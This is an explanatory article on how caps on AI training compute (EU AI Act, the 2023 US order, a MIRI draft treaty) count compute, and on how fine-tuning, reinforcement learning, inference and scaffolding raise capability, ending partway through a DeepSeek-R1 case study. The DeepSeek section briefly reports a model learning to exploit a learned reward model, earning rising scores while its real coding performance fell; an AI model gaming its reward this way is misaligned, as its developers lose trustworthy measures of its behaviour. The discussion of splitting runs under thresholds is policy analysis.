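# AI capability growth under training-run caps: post-training, inference compute and scaffolding

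## What does a cap on training runs limit?

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous calculation, called a training run, that sets the model's internal numbers. Many proposals to slow or halt AI development include a training-run cap, which prohibits training runs that use more than a stated amount of computation, or compute. The unit of compute is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Training runs use so many FLOP that people compare them by order of magnitude, or factor of ten. A run of 10^25 FLOP is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10^24.

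Training is only one way to use compute to make a system more capable, and some improvements need hardly any compute. How much a cap limits capability growth therefore depends on what its drafters chose to count.

### One model, from pretraining to use

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained in the usual stages. It began as a large set of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict text or other data. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts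 the compute used to train V3 at about 3×10^24 FLOP. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

Post-training covers any training that changes the weights after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. It also includes reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek produced its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, estimates that this step took one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining took about 3×10^24 FLOP, the reinforcement learning took roughly 6×10^23. Post-training can teach a model something new or draw out an ability the model already has but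 does not reliably show, which researchers call elicitation.

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. Every answer the model then gives costs inference compute, the computation spent when a trained model runs. Users can choose to spend more of it. They can let the model reason at length before it answers, or they can sample many answers and pick one. (Researchers report the second kind of result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.)

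The last layer is the scaffold, or harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated steps without changing its weights. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic connects its Claude model to external tools and databases, making it a far better coding assistant with no additional training. Scaffolds tend to raise inference costs because the model takes many steps instead of one.

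DeepSeek released V3 as an open-weights model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. People who had no part in building V3 can therefore do everything that comes after pretraining, provided they have the chips.

### Why regulators count training compute

The case for compute as a yardstick starts with scaling laws, which relate the compute spent on pretraining to a model's prediction error. More compute gave lower error, and lower error tended to go with better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers cannot easily dodge a compute measure, because with a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a weaker model. Benchmark scores are easier to game. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

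Timing matters just as much for a rule that has to bind before a model exists. Developers plan large runs carefully because chips are expensive, and the plan yields an estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the two standard methods. For many large language models the first is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The second method works from the hardware:

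C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed the run achieves. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which at 50% utilisation gives about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The first calculation needs only a design, and the second needs only usage records. A cloud company can confirm the second without seeing the model or its data, a point on which Heim and Koessler lay some weight.

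They acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are loose. So they want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing, and would not generally let compute alone determine which safety measures a developer must take. A prohibition relies much more heavily on the compute figure than a filter does.

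They also recommend counting pretraining alone, for three reasons: the scaling laws describe pretraining; fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model; and regulators would have to measure again each time somebody fine-tuned a model. The second reason is weaker now, since R1-Zero's reinforcement learning already used a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted their AI law, and the proxy has weakened since then largely because of methods that the older rules count partly or not at all. The third reason still applies, because thousands of people can fine-tune a published model and nobody has a list of them.

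### Reporting thresholds

The compute figures in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order are reporting thresholds. Developers can lawfully train models above them but take on legal duties when they do.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Act then classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, which can be before training ends. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that is below the threshold. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether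 a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines only since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the weights.

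The two regimes also counted compute differently. Epoch AI describes the American method as adding pretraining and post-training compute, leaving out synthetic data (training material that a model generates). The Commission's general rule is broader. A provider assessing whether its model crosses 10^25 should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Discarded output is included, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. By the same logic, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning ought to count, although the guidelines do not mention them.

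The Commission's list of exclusions is where a developer would look for room:

- compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- compute used to train the larger "parent" or "teacher" model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one
- compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
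- evaluations, safety testing, and exploratory research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it

The uncounted compute can be large. For phi-4, a model whose developers relied unusually heavily on synthetic text, Epoch AI estimates that generating the text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. In distillation, training the uncounted teacher may have taken far more compute than training the student. A developer can therefore train a small model that gets much of its ability from a huge one, and report only the small run.

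The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider with their own duties, so the Commission supplied a test. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

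For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 10^24 FLOP. An outside firm that repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on V3 would use about a fifth and stay under the indicative threshold, even if the model improved a great deal. The Commission observed in 2025 that few modifications would meet this criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". By contrast, the original developer's later reinforcement learning adds to the model's cumulative total, because the Commission treats everything that developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

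### A draft prohibition with three thresholds

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a proposed treaty, written by Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team. MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. No government has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The text is useful here because it turns the general idea of a cap into definitions precise enough to test.

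The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and those limits, a developer would have to submit its code, data and a compute estimate to an international technical body. It would also have to use only approved techniques and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could exempt particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

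The draft defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by gradient methods (the small error-reducing shifts described above) or by another form of search or learning. The definition names pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, iterative self-play and large-scale searches over training settings that update parameters. Including these searches prevents a developer from relabelling a big run as a set of experiments. The draft counts FLOP as the higher of the raw number of operations and the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer could not lower the count by using less precise number formats.

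The draft defines "post-training" as a training run that follows a model's pretraining, and it also counts any training on a model created before the treaty took effect. Without that addition, a developer could resume pretraining an old base model and claim the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP. Oddly, the rule means a lab could not use 5×10^23 FLOP to improve a small old model but could apply for permission to use the same amount to train a new model from scratch.

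These limits do not cover inference because it does not optimise parameters. The draft makes this exclusion explicit in a separate definition of "methods used to create frontier models". The definition covers architectures, data generation, training algorithms and post-training, but excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". Scaffolding is also outside the limits because it wraps software around a model without changing its weights.

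The thresholds sit below what leading developers had already done by 2025:

| Compute (FLOP) | What sits there |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: monitoring begins |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: limit for post-training. EU: indicative line for a general-purpose model |
| about 6×10^23 | Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, from Epoch AI's one-fifth ratio |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: limit for any training run |
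| about 3×10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| about 5×10^24 | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | US federal order of 2023: reporting duties |

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number above 10^25 at about 30, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. The treaty would not remove any of these models. Many have open weights, and the drafters consider it infeasible to stop people from running them. They think it is feasible to stop large modifications, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit on post-training. That limit equals about 3% of the original training compute for DeepSeek-V3 and 1% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have exceeded it about sixfold. The EU's one-third test, by contrast,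 grows with the model's original training compute, so it allows the most unreported modification on the largest models.

The drafters would rather limit capability directly. They cap compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and they set the caps low to leave a margin for better algorithms. Limits on hardware reinforce the caps. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100 chips. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, ten weeks for 10^23 and two years for 10^24.

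The articles that define and impose the thresholds leave open how to count repeated runs and synthetic data. The limits apply to each run, and neither article adds up successive runs on the same model, so a developer might propose several post-training runs of 9×10^22 FLOP each. Inspectors could refuse them because each exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but the cap itself would not stop the sequence. Runs just under 10^22 FLOP would not even come before an inspector. When a fixed model generates text for a later run, its parameters don't change, so this does not look like training under the draft's definition, yet the drafters list data generation among the methods for creating frontier models. A treaty body could settle either point with a sentence, which would matter a good deal for models that learn from their own output.

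### What each kind of cap reaches

The table below compares the MIRI draft with two simpler designs. A cap on pretraining alone counts compute as Heim and Koessler do. A cap on all training adds up every stage of one model's training, roughly as the Commission does, and bans any training past the limit. If that limit were 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b could not be trained further, because they already exceed it. The MIRI draft is more lenient towards such models because it gives them a small new allowance. "Free" in the table means only that the training limit does not apply; the MIRI draft also restricts research and monitors chips.

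| Route to higher capability | Cap on pretraining only | Cap on all training | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Ban above the cap | Ban above the cap | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; permission needed from 10^22 |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on an existing model | Free | Only what remains under the cap; nothing for models already past it | Ban above 10^23 FLOP per run; permission needed from 10^22 |
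| Generating synthetic data for later training | Free | Depends on the counting rule; the EU method counts data that is not public | Unsettled; the later training run counts |
| Distilling an existing large model into a new small one | Student's pretraining counts; teacher's earlier training does not | Student's training counts; under the EU method the teacher's does not | Student's run counts; no rule adds the teacher's |
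| Longer reasoning or more attempts at inference | Free | Free | Free |
| Scaffolds, tools and prompts | Free | Free | Free |
| Better algorithms at the same training compute | Free | Free | Free below 10^22 FLOP; only approved techniques above it |

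## How are gains made after pretraining measured?

Fine-tuning might raise a model's score on a mathematics test by eight percentage points, and a web browser might raise its score on a factual knowledge test by the same amount. Those figures don't show which improvement is larger, because scores rise faster with model size on some tests than on others. Researchers therefore ask how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement, and call this the compute-equivalent gain. The unit is useful for discussing caps because it expresses improvements that a cap may not cover in terms of pretraining compute, which the cap limits.

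### The definition

Let S0(C) be the score of an unenhanced model whose developers used training compute C as efficiently as they could. An enhanced model trained with the same C scores s. The gain is

C' / C, where S0(C') = s.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Unenhanced models score 40% when trained with 10^24 FLOP and 50% with 10^25, and between those points the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Fine-tuning lifts the 10^24 model to 47%. An unenhanced model would need 10^24.7 FLOP to score 47%, which is about five times the compute, so the gain is about 5.

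When scores rise in a straight line like this, the gain equals 10^(d/m), where d is the number of points the enhancement adds and m is the number of points that ten times more compute adds. In the example, d is 7 and m is 10. On a test where ten times more compute adds only two points, the same seven-point improvement would give a gain of more than 3,000. A very large gain can therefore mean either that the enhancement works very well or that more pretraining compute barely raises scores on that test.

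### A survey without experiments

Davidson, Denain and colleagues named the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and applied it to "post-training enhancements", which they sorted into five types. Their term is broader than post-training because it includes prompts, scaffolds and repeated sampling, which don't change the model's weights.

| Type | Example | Estimated gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute |
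|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which prompts a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
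| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Orca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues used only published results. They looked for cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger unenhanced one, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's to get a lower bound on the gain. In the verifier case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths word problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to predict whether a solution was correct, chose one. The pair beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken an estimated 26 times as much compute to train. When a paper had results for at least three sizes of unenhanced model, Davidson and colleagues could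 fit a curve instead.

Epoch AI's web summary of the survey gives the best-known figure, that some enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The 1% covers one-time training but not the extra inference. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% of pretraining compute would be about 3×10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would require permission for a run of that size but would not ban it. A run using 0.1% of pretraining compute would fall below the draft's monitoring threshold.

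The individual estimates are less reliable than the range suggests. The figure for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. It scored lower than a model trained with the same compute could have, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one without chain of thought, so the formula gave a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

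Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from fine-tuning PaLM on scientific text, which produced Minerva, and taking a majority vote among many answers. The gain was 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 6 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. They considered some of these estimates implausible and attributed them to fitting a straight line. They also warned that researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their own technique does best.

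### The first reasoning models

In 2025 Epoch AI applied the measure to o1, the first model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch compared o1 with GPT-4o, which lacks that training. o1 did far better on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH Level 5, a set of high-school competition problems.

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It measured o1's gain by dividing the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's training compute. The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond and around 10-fold on MATH Level 5 and a mock maths competition. o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o.

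This calculation assumes that o1 is GPT-4o plus reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks this is likely, but if o1 started from a better base model, some of the ninefold gain came from pretraining. A second comparison, between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, relies on a similar guess and gave a gain of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate near 10 times.

The Claude comparison also gives some idea of how much came from training and how much from longer answers, because users can switch Claude 3.7's extended thinking on and off. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally, which for a total of 10 means roughly threefold each. Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, and switching it on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Someone who pays for that output on every question has bought something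 quite different from a model with ten times the pretraining, which would give its better answers without the extra tokens. (A later section takes up the exchange rate between training and inference compute.)

Another error probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Successive GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve is steeper than compute alone would make it. The steeper curve reaches o1's score at a lower level of compute, so the estimated gain is too low.

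The gain also varied by task. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from ordinary to reasoning models on about 10% of the benchmarks where it could compare them, and little improvement on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five percentage points. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks favour questions with checkable answers, which reasoning training handles best.

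### Gains change with scale and with the baseline

A cap would hold models at a particular scale, so it matters whether a gain measured at one scale carries over to another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this for changes to pretraining in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which is the basis of current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

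Gains measured over time also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficiency technique, mixture of experts. The gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. The measured gain can therefore rise steeply even when the method hasn't improved. Gundlach and colleagues left post-training methods out of their experiments, and these may behave differently, but Davidson and colleagues saw signs that their gains also depend on scale. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

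### Do two gains multiply?

If fine-tuning is worth a factor of 5 and a scaffold a factor of 10, the two together could be worth a factor of 50, or little more than 10 if they fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining methods gives diminishing returns but had too little data to measure this.

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, needed an answer anyway. They wrote this 2024 forecast for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, because the abilities of a published or stolen model can grow as people find new ways to enhance it. They adjusted the published gains by judgement to fit an imagined "average task", combined them within each of the five types, and ranked the five totals from largest (G0) to smallest (G4). Their formula for the overall gain is

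G0 × G1^M × G2^(M²) × G3^(M³) × G4^(M⁴).

The constant M sets how well different types of gain combine. At M = 1 the gains multiply in full, and at M = 0 only the largest counts. The value of 0.6 was chosen from spot checks and intuition.

By late 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these would give about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000 with the constant M set to 0.6. Lifland and colleagues also considered values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and across that range the result varies from about 1,200 to more than 2 million. The result therefore depends mostly on M, for which they had almost no evidence.

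Their main result was that the total gain had grown by one order of magnitude a year, or by between 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude for other values of M. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Researchers had spent more and more compute on enhancements over the period, and the gains came from many base models. Under a cap, the question is instead how far one fixed base model can improve. Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns in that case, and thought it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming.

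The few direct measurements of combined gains disagree. On HotpotQA, a test of multi-step questions, one scaffold had an estimated gain of 4 and another had 400. Together they reached about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 expected if the gains multiplied fully. The estimates of 400 and 1,850 both rest on a line through two data points. Gundlach and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments, but on pretraining. Multiplying the separate gains from each change predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the model with all the changes achieved 7.9.

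### Measuring scores instead

Lifland and colleagues ended up recommending that researchers track raw performance, and the most useful recent work does so. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for any training run, that score was 83% for following instructions, 56% on a broad knowledge test called MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead estimates a compute multiplier of 16 to 60 a year, but that figure combines post-training with better pretraining.

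Zhang and colleagues tested whether better post-training was raising these limits by fitting their curves to one period and checking them against the next. The limits barely moved on four benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. Among newer models, the rise in mathematics was mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Some of that increase may come from pretraining, because newer small models can train on much more text.

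Their data also show a weakness in the compute-equivalent gain. The definition requires unenhanced scores to rise with compute, but larger base models often score below smaller ones. In that case S0(C') = s can have several solutions or none. Scores after post-training rise much more regularly. But this approach counts only the base model's pretraining compute, and an unusual method could exceed the estimated limit.

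Davidson and colleagues had asked for controlled experiments on one family of models, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports one. It covers 10 model sizes and 11 pretraining budgets, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on puzzles after pretraining. Fine-tuning on answers alone improved pass@1 at every scale, but its benefit to pass@16 shrank as the models grew, so the size of the gain depended on the number of attempts allowed. For a given model size, more pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning. The largest budget was 6.5×10^19 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the MIRI draft's limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the pattern holds for models near a cap.

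For drafters of a cap, a compute-equivalent gain is most useful as a rough safety margin for a particular ability. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers use such a margin, applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. For science questions, Epoch AI's estimate is a reason to allow for at least a tenfold gain from reasoning training and longer answers. The estimate doesn't justify treating a 10^24 FLOP cap as a 10^25 FLOP cap for every ability, because the same training did almost nothing for performance on some other tasks.

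## How much has reinforcement learning added to existing base models?

Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for o1 depends on a guess about which base model OpenAI started from. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), by contrast, names the base model, describes the training method, and gives the number of training steps, the chip-hours and the scores at several stages. Its two main models, R1-Zero and R1, were both built on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, while R1 was trained with a mixture of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

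### How the training works

DeepSeek's algorithm has the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One training step goes as follows:

1. The developer draws a batch of problems whose answers a program can check. For R1-Zero the batch was 32 problems.
2. The model writes several answers to each problem (16 for R1-Zero). It chooses each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. A program scores every answer, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
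4. The algorithm compares each score with the average score for the same problem.
5. It then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step gives each answer an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r_i is the reward for answer i and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem.

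In an invented example, a model answers one problem four times and gets only the first answer right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

To see what these numbers do to the weights, imagine a model with a single weight, w, which sets the chance p that it answers correctly:

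p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

At w = −1.10, p is 25%. A small increase in w raises the logarithm of a right answer's probability at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.75. It lowers the logarithm of a wrong answer's probability at a rate of p, or 0.25. GRPO multiplies each rate by the answer's advantage and averages over the four answers:

(1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.43.

With a step size of 0.5, w increases by about 0.22 to −0.88, and the chance of a right answer rises from 25% to 29%. Training DeepSeek-V3 works on the same principle, but with 671 billion weights instead of one and an average over 512 answers at each step.

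GRPO also limits how much the model can change. It stops rewarding an adjustment once an answer's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, and it penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this method can improve it. (Whether the result is a new ability or a more reliable old one is the subject of the next section.)

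Reinforcement learning also needs reliable scoring. DeepSeek's training data included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-competition questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. For R1-Zero, they used fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the required layout. When they later tried a learned reward model that scored answers for helpfulness, the model being trained learned to earn higher and higher scores while its performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. They therefore used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

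### From maths problems to software agents

The same procedure can train an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions instead of writing one answer. In a software task, the model gets a code repository and a description of a fault. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and edits the code. When it finishes, the repository's tests determine the reward. GRPO can then compare several complete attempts at the same task, as it compares several answers to a maths question.

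Agent training is slower because each attempt may contain many actions and the tests take time. Even for ordinary questions, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference, since the model has to write many answers for each adjustment to its weights. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had 8,000 bug-fixing problems with tests, but they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long.

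In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained a model with large-scale reinforcement learning in an environment that closely imitates the company's product. The model practises with the kind of tools that customers will later give it. This probably makes the training more useful, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the model has improved generally and how much it has adapted to one scaffold.

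### What R1-Zero gained

The standard example of R1-Zero's improvement is its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for high-school students. Epoch AI reports a rise from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, while Guo and colleagues report a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. Both show a very large improvement from the same starting weights, and their final scores differ by about two problems. Taking a majority vote among R1-Zero's answers raised the final score to 86.7%.

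R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. It soon scored 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels of the MATH dataset and stayed there. On the hardest level, its score rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, although the reward included no term for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. So the AIME score reflects both the trained weights and the use of much more inference compute than the base model used at the start.

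### How much compute did it take?

The one-fifth estimate, about 6×10^23 FLOP, would put R1-Zero at six times the MIRI draft's post-training limit. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* acknowledges that the estimate has many uncertainties.

DeepSeek's own figures point to a smaller run. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If an H800 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and the run achieved 30% of that, the total is

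101,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.1×10^23 FLOP,

or about 4% of V3's pretraining. The costs agree with this. DeepSeek prices R1-Zero's training at $202,000, while Epoch AI puts V3's at about $6 million at the same hourly rate, which makes R1-Zero about 3% as expensive.

The one-fifth estimate is also doubtful because it assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would total about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the assumed number. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the total would be at most about 6×10^22 FLOP, excluding the extra compute for attention in long answers.

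The chip-hour figure is probably the best of the three, although it depends on the utilisation rate. At 30% utilisation, R1-Zero would be just over MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP, and at 25% it would be just under. MIRI's draft might therefore have prohibited R1-Zero or allowed it with permission, depending on more precise measurements than DeepSeek has needed to make. A cap on pretraining alone would have allowed it on any estimate.

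The draft counts each run separately, which also matters here. R1-Zero's training consists of 26 stretches of 400 steps, each starting with a new reference model. On the chip-hour estimate, a stretch takes about 4×10^21 FLOP, less than half the amount at which MIRI's monitoring begins. If a developer could present each stretch as a separate run, inspectors would see none of them. On Epoch AI's estimate, each stretch takes about 2.3×10^22 FLOP, which would require permission but is still well below the threshold for the ban.

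None of these figures includes the research that made the run possible. DeepSeek first experimented with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model on other chips, and its published cost table covers only the final runs and creating the fine-tuning data.

### The DeepSeek-V3 family

DeepSeek-V3 had already had some post-training, so it is a stricter baseline than the base model. It scored 39.2% on AIME and R1 scored 79.8%, a gain of about 41 points. R1-Zero, by comparison, gained 62 points over the raw base model. Both comparisons are fair, but the smaller gain is the one DeepSeek's customers would have noticed in moving from V3 to R1.

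Guo and colleagues tested V3, R1-Zero and R1 on the same benchmarks. All three models share one base.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition maths) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
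| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek's models improved most on the tasks that got the most reinforcement learning. They made very large gains in competition maths and competition programming, for which the training data had plenty of checkable problems. In software engineering, where DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning, the score rose by seven points between V3 and R1. R1-Zero on its own was a poor assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in one answer, followed instructions badly and was far worse than V3 at editing code.

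DeepSeek repaired this in four stages when it made R1:

- It fine-tuned the V3 base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, which it had prepared from R1-Zero's output. AIME performance was only 59.0% at this point.
- A first round of reinforcement learning brought AIME back up to 74.0%.
- DeepSeek then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. The Aider score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%.
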